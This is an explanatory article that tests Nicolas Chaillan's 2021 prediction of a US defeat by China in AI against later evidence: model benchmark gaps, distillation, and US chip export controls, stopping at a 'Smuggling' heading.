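# How Nicolas Chaillan's 2021 prediction of US defeat in AI has held up

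## What did Chaillan predict in 2021, and what did he later say he meant?

Nicolas Chaillan, a French-born American software entrepreneur, was the first chief software officer of the US Air Force from 2019 to 2021. On 10 October 2021, weeks after he announced his resignation, the Financial Times published an interview in which he said that the United States had no fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years. He was speaking of artificial intelligence (AI), machine learning and cyber capabilities, and he added that the contest was "already over". Media outlets reported the remark as a verdict of defeat, with headlines such as DW's *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says* (2021). Chaillan rejected that reading the same day and said he had meant a warning. In 2025 he gave a different account, saying he had only ever meant the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense.

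These versions make different claims and fall due at different times, so any fair test has to begin by pulling them apart.

### The job and the resignation letter

Chaillan was writing code by age seven and started his own companies in France at 15, according to Nextgov's *The Air Force’s First Software Chief Stepped Down* (2021). The 2015 Paris terrorist attacks made him want to do something more useful than "another stupid mobile application". Within months he became a US citizen and joined the Department of Homeland Security. The Pentagon hired him in August 2018 as a "highly qualified expert", a contract position that bypasses the normal hiring process. FedScoop reported that he advised on cloud security before moving to the Air Force job in May 2019.

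Chaillan's specialty was DevSecOps, a method in which programmers, security staff and operators work together and release small updates continuously, instead of delivering one large system after several years. He helped lead the Pentagon's adoption of it and helped build Platform One, a shared set of tools that military teams use to write and deploy their own software. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, one result was that the Air Force could update a U-2 spy plane's software in flight. His record was in delivering software, and AI was part of it mainly as one more thing that faster delivery would let the Air Force put on its aircraft.

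Chaillan announced his resignation in a letter on LinkedIn on 2 September 2021. Most of the letter is about his working conditions. "My office still has no billet [authorized staff post] and no funding," he wrote, in a line quoted in Defense One's *US Air Force’s First Software Chief Steps Down*. He objected that the Pentagon put majors and lieutenant colonels with no background in IT in charge of systems for one to four million users. He finally left over Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a plan to connect the sensors of all the armed services in one network. The Joint Staff had asked him for a first working version within four months, then told him that the next year's budget had no money for it. In the copy of his memo used for Nextgov/FCW's *Air Force chief software officer to resign*, he put the shortfall at $20 million.

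Chaillan wrote in the letter that in twenty years his children would have "no chance competing" with China because of its much larger population, and that America would have to win by being smarter and more efficient. So he had already given both the long time frame and the condition for avoiding defeat a month before the Financial Times interview. He seems to have based the time frame on his family rather than on any model of technical progress, since he told The Washington Times (2021) that he had begun to wonder what chance his daughters would have in 20 years.

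### What he said, in order

Chaillan gave the starkest version of his prediction in his 10 October interview with the Financial Times. "We have no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years," he said, calling the matter "already a done deal". He said whether it took a war was "kind of anecdotal", since China was set to control everything from media narratives to geopolitics. Reuters' *China heading for global dominance in key emerging technologies*, which relays the interview, also includes a forecast that China would dominate AI, synthetic biology and genetics within about a decade. That forecast came from Western intelligence assessments, but the story's subheading wrongly attributes it to Chaillan.

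Chaillan posted a correction on LinkedIn and Twitter the same Sunday. "I never said we lost," he wrote, in a post that The Western Journal's *US Cybersecurity Official Resigns Because 'We Have No Competing Fighting Chance'* (2021) reproduced. According to him, he had said that "if we don't wake up NOW" the country would have no chance of winning in 15 years. He added that the Chinese were "leading in AI and Cyber NOW", not in ten years as some official reports said. Overt Defense's *Former Air Force Chief Software Officer* (2021) interpreted the post as a complaint of misquotation. But Chaillan didn't dispute any particular sentence of the interview, and "I never said we lost" is hard to reconcile with "it is already over in my opinion".

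From then on, Chaillan kept to the warning. On 11 October he told The Washington Times that "we have not lost the war" but that the US did not have the luxury of time. By 14 October he was arguing on LinkedIn with Raj Iyer, the Army's chief information officer, who had called his assessment "absolutely not true". Chaillan called Iyer incompetent, demanded his resignation and said of losing the AI war, "I said we will if we don't wake up". The War Zone's *Ex-Air Force Tech Boss Eviscerates Pentagon For Already Losing The AI Race* covered the exchange.

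Chaillan's predicted time frame varied that week. It was 15 to 20 years in the Financial Times and 15 on LinkedIn. On 16 October it was "10 to 15 years from now", according to ASCF's *US and China Race to Control the Future Through Artificial Intelligence*.

Chaillan last restated his view in February 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed American investors with a new AI model. In *The DeepSeek Psyop Explained* (Jekielek, 2025), Jan Jekielek of The Epoch Times, who had also spoken to him in 2021, described Chaillan's old view as a belief that America had lost or was about to lose. Chaillan replied that he had always thought the country was doing well and that it was the Pentagon that was losing. He said American companies led China's, but the Department of Defense was "at least five years behind China" in adopting AI.

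That leaves three claims.

| Claim | Date and place | Content | When to judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "already lost" claim | Financial Times, 10 October 2021 | The contest with China is "already a done deal" | Now. If China had settled the contest in 2021, five years of events should show it |
| The conditional forecast | LinkedIn, 10 October 2021 | China leads now in AI and cyber, and unless the US changes course it cannot win in 15 years | The present-tense half now; the forecast from about 2036, or 2041 on the longer horizon of the interview |
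| The defense claim | Interview with Jekielek, February 2025 | US companies lead, but the Pentagon is at least five years behind China in using AI | Now, as far as evidence about the two militaries allows |

### Did he always mean the Pentagon?

Chaillan's 2021 statements support his 2025 account more than the 2021 headlines would suggest. Nearly every grievance in his resignation letter is about the Pentagon. In an interview later in October 2021, Fox News' *Former Pentagon official 'not surprised' by Chinese launch*, he acknowledged that AI from the American private sector was at the forefront, and said the problem was the government's failure to adopt it. According to the programme note for his first conversation with Jekielek, American Thought Leaders' *Nicolas Chaillan, Former Pentagon Software Chief*, he said that US companies still led in technology but would not share it with the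 Defense Department. This is close to the position he took in 2025, more than three years later.

But "always" is too strong. In the LinkedIn post he wrote to clear up a misunderstanding, Chaillan put China ahead "in AI and Cyber NOW" and mentioned no exception for American companies. A contest over media narratives and geopolitics is also not a contest between two defense ministries. In 2025 he blamed the confusion partly on his French accent, but an accent cannot explain the wording of a written post.

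Chaillan's statements are mostly consistent if by "leading in AI" he meant that the state was putting AI to use. He could then have believed in 2021 both that China led and that Google had the better technology. In American Thought Leaders' *US Has Fallen Behind in the Artificial Intelligence Race* (2021), the edited text of that first conversation, he says that China leads "because of their adoption of technology from their companies". Readers of the LinkedIn post had no way to know that he meant this. The defense claim is best read as one part of his 2021 argument that he later presented as the whole. The five-year figure first appears in 2025.

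### The trouble with "unless we wake up"

If China is plainly ahead in 2038, Chaillan was right, but if America is ahead, he can reply that it woke up, perhaps because of people like him. His forecast fails only if the United States carries on as before and does not lose, so scoring it requires knowing what would have counted as waking up.

Chaillan proposed a wide range of remedies. He told The Washington Times that the government should make DevSecOps and agile development (working in small, frequently tested steps) compulsory for new programs, and invest in IT services that the whole department shares. He told Fox News that officials should stop overclassifying information, so that technology companies could see the threat for themselves. He told Jekielek that the United States should bring back production of advanced chips and ban TikTok. It is unclear from his statements whether a government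 that brought back chip production but ignored the rest would count as having woken up.

They do make the forecast more specific in two other ways. First, they set a deadline for changing course. In Fox News' *Pentagon official resigns in protest over US lagging behind China* (2021), Chaillan rejects the idea that the country had five or ten years to react, "because by that time it's going to be too late". By his account, then, a US change of course that began only in 2026 or 2031 would not prevent defeat. Second, he argued that AI progress compounds, so whoever falls behind falls further behind each year. If China really led in 2021 and the United States did not change course, China's lead should have grown by 2026, so this part of the forecast can be checked before 2036.

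### The causes he gave

Chaillan named four main causes. In almost every interview he listed bureaucracy first, complaining that the Pentagon paid for expensive hardware such as the F-35 fighter and neglected software. He said the rocket company SpaceX could update its software in a day, while the government would take one to five years.

Chaillan also blamed Google's reluctance to work with the Pentagon, which he contrasted with China, where companies have to work with the state. He blamed debates over AI ethics too, and told The Washington Times that they took "50 to 60%" of the AI funding. He offered no breakdown to support that figure. In 2025 he was still making the complaint, and said he would give 5% of the budget to ethics and 95% to capabilities.

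The remaining cause Chaillan gave was China's larger population. "We are competing against 1.5B folks here," he wrote on LinkedIn. "Either we are smarter and more agile or we lose." The government could address the other causes, for example by cutting red tape or signing a contract with Google, but no reform would give the United States another billion people. This cause also applies to the whole country, not just the Defense Department. By 2025 he had connected population to AI, telling Jekielek that if AI lets one person do the work of up to 50, the side that starts with more people gains more from adopting it. That follows only if China adopts AI at least as well as the United States, which is the point in dispute.

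### The replies of 2021

Pentagon spokesman John Kirby responded mildly, saying "He's entitled to his views, of course," according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon not conceding AI and cyber dominance to China*. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall invited Chaillan to discuss his recommendations, and Chaillan said he had agreed to serve as an unpaid consultant.

Iyer went further, saying in Breaking Defense's *‘Absolutely Not True’* (2021) that across the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and their industrial partners, "we have the best AI technology". He granted China one advantage, in using AI, but his example was the control of its own population, not warfare. Chaillan replied that Army systems did not have AI built in, whatever Iyer told the public. They were partly addressing different questions, since Iyer was describing the technology that America and its companies possessed,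 while Chaillan was asking how much of it had reached soldiers.

Jim Waldo, a computer scientist at Harvard, told The Washington Times (2021) that he was less pessimistic. He called the idea that the military would lead AI research "sort of laughable", because so much of the investment was private. But he wanted the armed services to use more AI, and said, "We haven't lost yet, but we could if we don't invest in the future." This is fairly similar to Chaillan's clarification, though the tone differs.

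The most hostile reply, The Next Web's *Sorry former Pentagon expert, but China is nowhere near winning* (2021), called his statements propaganda and the idea of an American defeat laughable. Its main evidence was that Google was worth over a trillion dollars, about 18 times as much as Baidu, one of China's leading AI companies, and that American universities led in AI research. This has some force against the claim that the United States had "already lost". However, stock market value is a crude measure of AI strength, since Google's value also reflects its advertising business, and it doesn't show what an army does with the technology. The article also noted that many experts thought heavy state investment might let China overtake the United States, but dismissed this as conjecture.

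Chaillan's long-range warning was close to the official view. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, wrote in its 2021 report that China could surpass the United States as the world's leader in AI within a decade "if current trends do not change". But the commission judged that the United States was still ahead, with China closing in, while Chaillan said China already led and scoffed at reports to the contrary.

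### How much weight his word carries

Chaillan cited classified information to support that contrarian part. Silicon Valley engineers "don't see the classified stuff we see", he told The Washington Times. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it, and officials such as Iyer, who held a comparable post in the Army, reached the opposite conclusion. Chaillan was an excellent witness on how the Pentagon buys and runs software, but his jobs had given him much less reason to know the state of Chinese AI. He told Jekielek in 2025 that until about two years earlier he had been "not an AI guy whatsoever", and that his background was in security, software and cloud computing.

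Chaillan also had a commercial interest in arguing that the Pentagon was too slow to buy from private companies, though that doesn't make him wrong. Verdict pointed out that in October 2021 his LinkedIn profile listed him as founder and chief technology officer of Prevent Breach, a cybersecurity firm with federal agencies among its customers. By 2025 he was running Ask Sage, which supplies AI to the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) described it as in use by thousands of Pentagon teams.

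### What "ahead in AI" can mean

Much of the argument in 2021 depended on what it means to lead in AI, which nobody defined. The most familiar meaning is having the better models, the trained systems that write text or code or analyze images. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models, and a country leads in this sense if its companies make them.

Advanced chips and the data centers that house them determine how quickly a company can train its next model and how many customers it can serve. Chaillan himself told Jekielek in 2025 that better chips let companies release new generations of models sooner. But a country well behind on chips could still have good models for a while, through clever engineering or by learning from a rival's work.

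Being ahead can also mean using AI more widely in factories, offices and public services. A country that uses a second-best model in every factory may gain more from AI than one that uses the best model in only a few offices. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, from March 2026, describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's policy.

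Chaillan said in 2025 that he had meant military use all along, which is narrower still. How much models matter here is disputed. *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, an essay in The Cipher Brief, argues that the fastest military will win. An army needs secure networks, training, contracts and commanders who trust the software, and a frontier model supplies none of these. The defense claim holds only if the United States is ahead on models but behind on military use.

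## Has China overtaken the US in AI models since ChatGPT?

China has not overtaken the United States in AI models on measures that combine many kinds of task, but it has come much closer. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, experts estimated that China was two years or more behind. Estimates of the gap made in 2026 range from a few weeks to nine months.

### The position in 2021

Comparisons published in 2021 disagreed on where the two countries stood. In January, the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, gave the United States 44.6 points out of 100 in *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, against 32.0 for China and 23.3 for the European Union. It put the US ahead on talent, research, company development and hardware, and China ahead on data and adoption. In December, *The Great Tech Rivalry*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center by Graham Allison and colleagues, called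 China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in AI.

Neither report supports Chaillan's flat statement that the Chinese were "leading in AI and Cyber NOW". But he seems to have had adoption in mind, one of the two categories in which the Center for Data Innovation put China first.

ChatGPT then changed what people meant by AI. Gordon (2023), in *ChatGPT's rise has China scrambling to catch up*, recalled that China had recently seemed to have an early lead, because of its state funding, its output of research papers and the data its huge population supplied. None of this produced a ChatGPT. Baidu's answer, Ernie Bot, appeared in March 2023 and compared badly. When a user asked for the best age for a woman to marry, its reply was 20 to 25, with a warning that her value would fall afterwards. Some experts thought at the time that the US was three years or more ahead, according to Chow (2026), in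 *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*

This is hard to reconcile with the "already lost" claim, which Chaillan made only 13 months before ChatGPT came out. The US lead in models also shrank, which weakens his argument that AI progress compounds, so that whoever is behind falls further behind each year.

### DeepSeek, and Chaillan's account of it

The US lead first looked doubtful in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek built it on V3, a general model from the month before. DeepSeek's app topped the iPhone chart, and on 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost about 17% of its market value, nearly $600 billion. The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI had told senior US officials it was four to six months ahead of the competition, and that DeepSeek's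 advance caught officials off guard.

Two weeks later, Chaillan told Jekielek that the story was "fake news". He was right about the main point, that the best American models were still better. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz estimates in *On Kimi K3* (2026) that DeepSeek was roughly eight months behind at the time. He attributes the panic largely to the app being free, showing users the model's reasoning, and arriving just before several American releases.

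Chaillan's figures hold up much less well. The best known concerns cost. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek counted 2.788 million GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) on Nvidia's H800, and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

That figure covers only V3's final training run. The report excludes earlier research and experiments, and the figure also leaves out salaries, the price of the chips and the further training that produced R1. Anyone who took it for the full cost of building DeepSeek's models was badly misled, and Chaillan was right to object.

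But Chaillan said the true cost was "a thousand times more". That would be about $5.6 billion, or 2.8 billion GPU-hours at the same price. He also said DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running day and night, 50,000 chips would need more than six years to supply that many hours, and DeepSeek was founded only in 2023. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that all of DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. Even counting that whole amount as the cost of this one model gives only about 290 times the original $5.6 million.

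The figure of 50,000 chips is more accurate. SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000, but its count was a mix of Nvidia chips from the same generation, and only around 10,000 were H100s. Most of the others were versions that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market.

His last charge was that the people behind DeepSeek had bet against American shares and made "hundreds of billions". DeepSeek's owner is a hedge fund, so it could plausibly have made such a bet, but the sum is not credible. To make $200 billion from a 17% fall, a trader would have to bet against about $1.2 trillion of shares, a third of Nvidia's value. The data firm Ortex put the gains of all Nvidia short-sellers that day at about $6.6 billion. Chaillan offered no evidence that DeepSeek's owners were among them.

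### What the US government's tests found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, has since measured the gap several times. In November 2025 it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, by the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The model was the best from China up to then but still trailed the leading American ones, by amounts that varied widely between tests. It scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, compared with 89.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5, and it slightly beat GPT-5 on one set of competition mathematics problems. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40%, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.

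CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, gives the gap in months. CAISI used nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in five fields, from mathematics to cybersecurity, and borrowed its scoring method from the design of exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. CAISI fits all the abilities and difficulties together, which puts every model on one scale.

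On that scale DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times those of DeepSeek V4. The Chinese model performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's model looked stronger on the benchmarks the company chose itself, matching American models that were only two months old. Chaillan had complained in 2025 that DeepSeek trained its models to pass public tests, which would explain the difference. But selective reporting could also explain it, if DeepSeek published only the tests on which its model did well.

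CAISI has an interest in the result, since its parent agency, NIST, describes it as a key part of efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". But it fixed its set of benchmarks before it saw the results, and Epoch AI, a research institute without that mandate, found something similar. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model that topped the index in that period was American.

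### Kimi K3 and the claim that China has caught up

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model so far, meaning one whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run it. The next day, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), which relied on K3's rankings on the testing site Arena. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report called *China has caught up in frontier AI*. He argued that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks", as quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

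There was good evidence for this. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), pointed out that Fable 5 had been out for 37 days and GPT-5.6 Sol for seven. But K3 still trailed both overall, as Moonshot acknowledged.

A week after the release, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published a joint test of K3's hacking ability, *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The first part used 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, while the best US models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. The second part simulated a 32-step attack on a company network.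 K3 got to step 17 on average and the best US models to step 28.5, though K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

These results weaken Fedasiuk's claim but don't settle it, because they cover only one field and K3 may be unusually bad at it. The testers had also switched off the American models' safeguards, so they were measuring the capabilities US companies have, which exceed those they let customers use.

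Mowshowitz judged K3's overall abilities to be at least four months behind, with six months as his best guess. scaling01 calculated the gap on two indexes, and one result was about three times the other.

| Estimate for Kimi K3, July 2026 | Gap |
|---|---|
| Fedasiuk | "a matter of weeks" |
| scaling01, using the Artificial Analysis index | about 1.5 months |
| scaling01, using Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
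| Mowshowitz | at least 4 months, probably 6 |

### Why the estimates differ so much

The two indexes give different answers partly because of what goes into them. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of short coding tasks and agentic tasks, in which the model takes a series of actions on its own. scaling01 suggests that one possible reason for China's fast progress on this index is that developers can easily train for what it tests. Epoch AI's index accounts for the difficulty of each test and depends less on anyone's choice of weights, so it is more believable on general ability, though the Artificial Analysis index may be a better guide to everyday usefulness.

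Public tests also overstate the ability of models trained for them. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on a public set of competition mathematics problems. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting a program in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. Difficulty probably explains some of the contrast too, since two models that can solve nearly everything on an easy test will get similar scores even if one is much more capable.

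For the same reason, a small percentage gap can hide a long delay. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), which also cites Stanford's AI Index figure of 2.7% for March. CAISI found the eight-month lag in April, only a month after Stanford's figure. The two findings are compatible if the last few percentage points take many months to gain.

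The amount of progress made in a month also varies. The testing organization METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that the length of tasks that models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. METR measures length by the time a skilled person would need, and most of the tasks involve software. At that pace, an eight-month lag means a difference in task length of a factor of 2^(8/3.6), or about 4.7. If the best American model could handle ten-hour tasks, a Chinese model eight months behind would handle tasks of about two hours.

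In early 2025 METR had put the doubling time at about seven months. At that rate, DeepSeek, which was eight months behind in January 2025, trailed by a factor of 2.2. Kimi K3, which was six months behind in 2026, trailed by a factor of 3.2. So the gap may have shrunk in months but grown in capability, at least for software. Mowshowitz seems to have meant something like this when he wrote that "the months are denser now".

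All these estimates measure how long ago the US had a model as good as China's best. scaling01 also estimated that China would need between 6.6 and 12.5 months to match Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected partners. Anthropic's own staff had been using it since February, and comparisons of publicly released models miss head starts like this.

### How much China owes to American models

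Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which shows how common the practice has become. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. Distillation isn't illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models.

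In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. One US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

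The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could explain K3's weak hacking scores. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so anyone copying its models' answers would get few examples of that skill. The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial, and Fable had been public for barely five weeks. Dean Ball of OpenAI, which has good reason to blame distillation, said that distillation could not account for K3's performance, according to Flanders-China.

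Better evidence came in November, after OpenAI and Anthropic had made distillation harder. The Chinese company Z.ai missed its planned release date for GLM-5.5, partly because of these safeguards, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is one account of one model, but it suggests that access to American models' outputs was useful. It also matters for the conditional forecast, because a country can stay close behind by learning from its rival's models but has to make its own advances to pass them. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

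### Estimates from late 2026

The newest estimates suggest that the gap has narrowed but could widen again. In October, China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, quoted Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who said that before DeepSeek the gap was two or three years, and that it had since narrowed to two or three months. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls and the crackdown on distillation. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases could double from six months to a year if it loses access to computing power abroad.

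On 1 December, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argued in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* that a more useful question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. The answer, they wrote, depends on how much of China's AI ability is homegrown and how much comes from American models, smuggled chips and other US sources. Nobody has measured these shares well.

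### Open models, prices and people

China's position is strongest in open-weight models. Kimi K3 was the most capable of these when it came out. In the 30 days to early October, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. OpenRouter's figures leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Low prices are a large part of the Chinese models' appeal. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. The price advantage is smaller near the frontier. K3 cost an average of $0.95 per task in Artificial Analysis's tests, against $2.75 for Fable 5 but only $1.06 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

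China has also gained researchers, which is relevant to Chaillan's argument that its larger population would eventually give it an advantage. The think tank Carnegie China traced the careers of more than 10,000 authors with papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and found that 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). In 2022, the US led by 46% to 27%. China also trains many of its own researchers. Stanford HAI, a research institute, found that over half of the more than 200 DeepSeek researchers it studied had never left China for their schooling.

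This is the best evidence for the population argument, but it has limits. China's population did not grow between 2022 and 2025, so population size cannot explain such a fast change. Carnegie China points to jobs in the Chinese AI industry and to tighter American visa rules, which the US government could change. The US has also kept most of the Chinese researchers it already had. Of 100 who worked at American organizations in 2019, 87 were still in the country in 2025, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

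More researchers also help less if each has fewer chips. When Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, visited Moonshot, he shocked the Kimi researchers by joking that an average OpenAI researcher might have the equivalent of a few thousand H100s.

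## Have US chip export controls kept China behind?

US export controls have left China with much less computing power than its companies wanted to buy. But the controls did not create the US lead in AI, and Chinese models trail American ones by less than the chip shortage would suggest.

Chaillan had said the US would lose unless it changed course. Restricting chip sales to China from October 2022 was a large change of course, though not one he had proposed. If the controls are the reason China is behind, today's US lead is weak evidence against his prediction. The lead is stronger evidence against it if the US would have been ahead anyway, because the US would then have kept its lead so far without the reforms he thought essential.

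### What the rules restrict

Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, spread across many chips that constantly exchange results. OpenAI used about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. By 2025 the largest systems had more than 100,000, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the growth in computing power used to train the most notable models at 4.1 times a year. Companies need still more chips to serve their customers. After releasing R1, DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service, presumably because it had too few chips, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025).

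In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the first AI chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It covered advanced chips, the equipment for making them and computers containing them. Days later, BIS restricted Americans from helping certain Chinese chip plants.

For chips, BIS used a score now called total processing performance:

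score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A chip needed a license for China if it scored at least 4,800 on a measure of computing speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and later the H800, versions of the A100 and H100 that computed as fast for AI work but had slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, so computing speed alone could trigger the rule. It also limited computing power per unit of chip area, so that companies could not get around the speed threshold by buying larger numbers of small, dense chips. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H100's computing speed, but its very fast memory made it useful for running models, if not for training them.

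The limits on equipment have probably done more lasting damage. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print very fine circuits, cost over $100 million each and come only from the Dutch company ASML. According to AI Frontiers, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would have received its first in 2019 without US pressure on the Netherlands. That was two years before Chaillan's interview, so the approach he wanted America to change already included one of the most effective restrictions.

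### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

US policy then swung back and forth. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which imposed licensing requirements worldwide and gave companies until 15 May to comply. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 chip in April, and in May it said it would not enforce the Biden rule. In July, Trump allowed H20 sales again in return for a share of the revenue, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*. Beijing then restricted imports of the chip.

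In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which computes more than six times as fast as the H20. BIS put this into effect in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a performance score below 21,000, which includes the H200 at about 15,800. Among other conditions, a seller may ship China no more than half as many units of a product as it ships to US customers.

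Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved licenses for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to send to China, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records label these chips "Approved, not shipped".

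By 2026, China's shortage was partly its own government's choice. For months, no H200s arrived. Washington required Chinese buyers to use them inside China, while Beijing told its companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. The first limited deliveries came in August 2026, under import licenses that Beijing granted case by case, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

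### How far behind China is in computing power

According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. China's true share may be higher. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats counts of China's known AI computing systems as lower bounds because so much of its infrastructure is hidden. Even if China's share were double the estimate, the US would have more than three times as much.

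The difference in production is even larger. Epoch AI compares the production of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, with Nvidia's by calculating how many H100s would match the computing speed of each company's chips.

| Estimated output, 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's. Its best chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone.

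Forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, but Epoch AI now estimates that it made 800,000. The Council on Foreign Relations had used 800,000 as a deliberately extreme assumption in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Even so, it calculated that Huawei's output of computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia is growing so fast. Much of Huawei's production also depended on foreign parts. A shell company illegally obtained more than 2 million chips for Huawei from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and Huawei stockpiled South Korean memory.

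Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. DeepSeek reportedly plans a site with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips, according to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026). That would be about half of the roughly 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, but would only match the computing speed of about 80,000 H100s.

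### Smuggling

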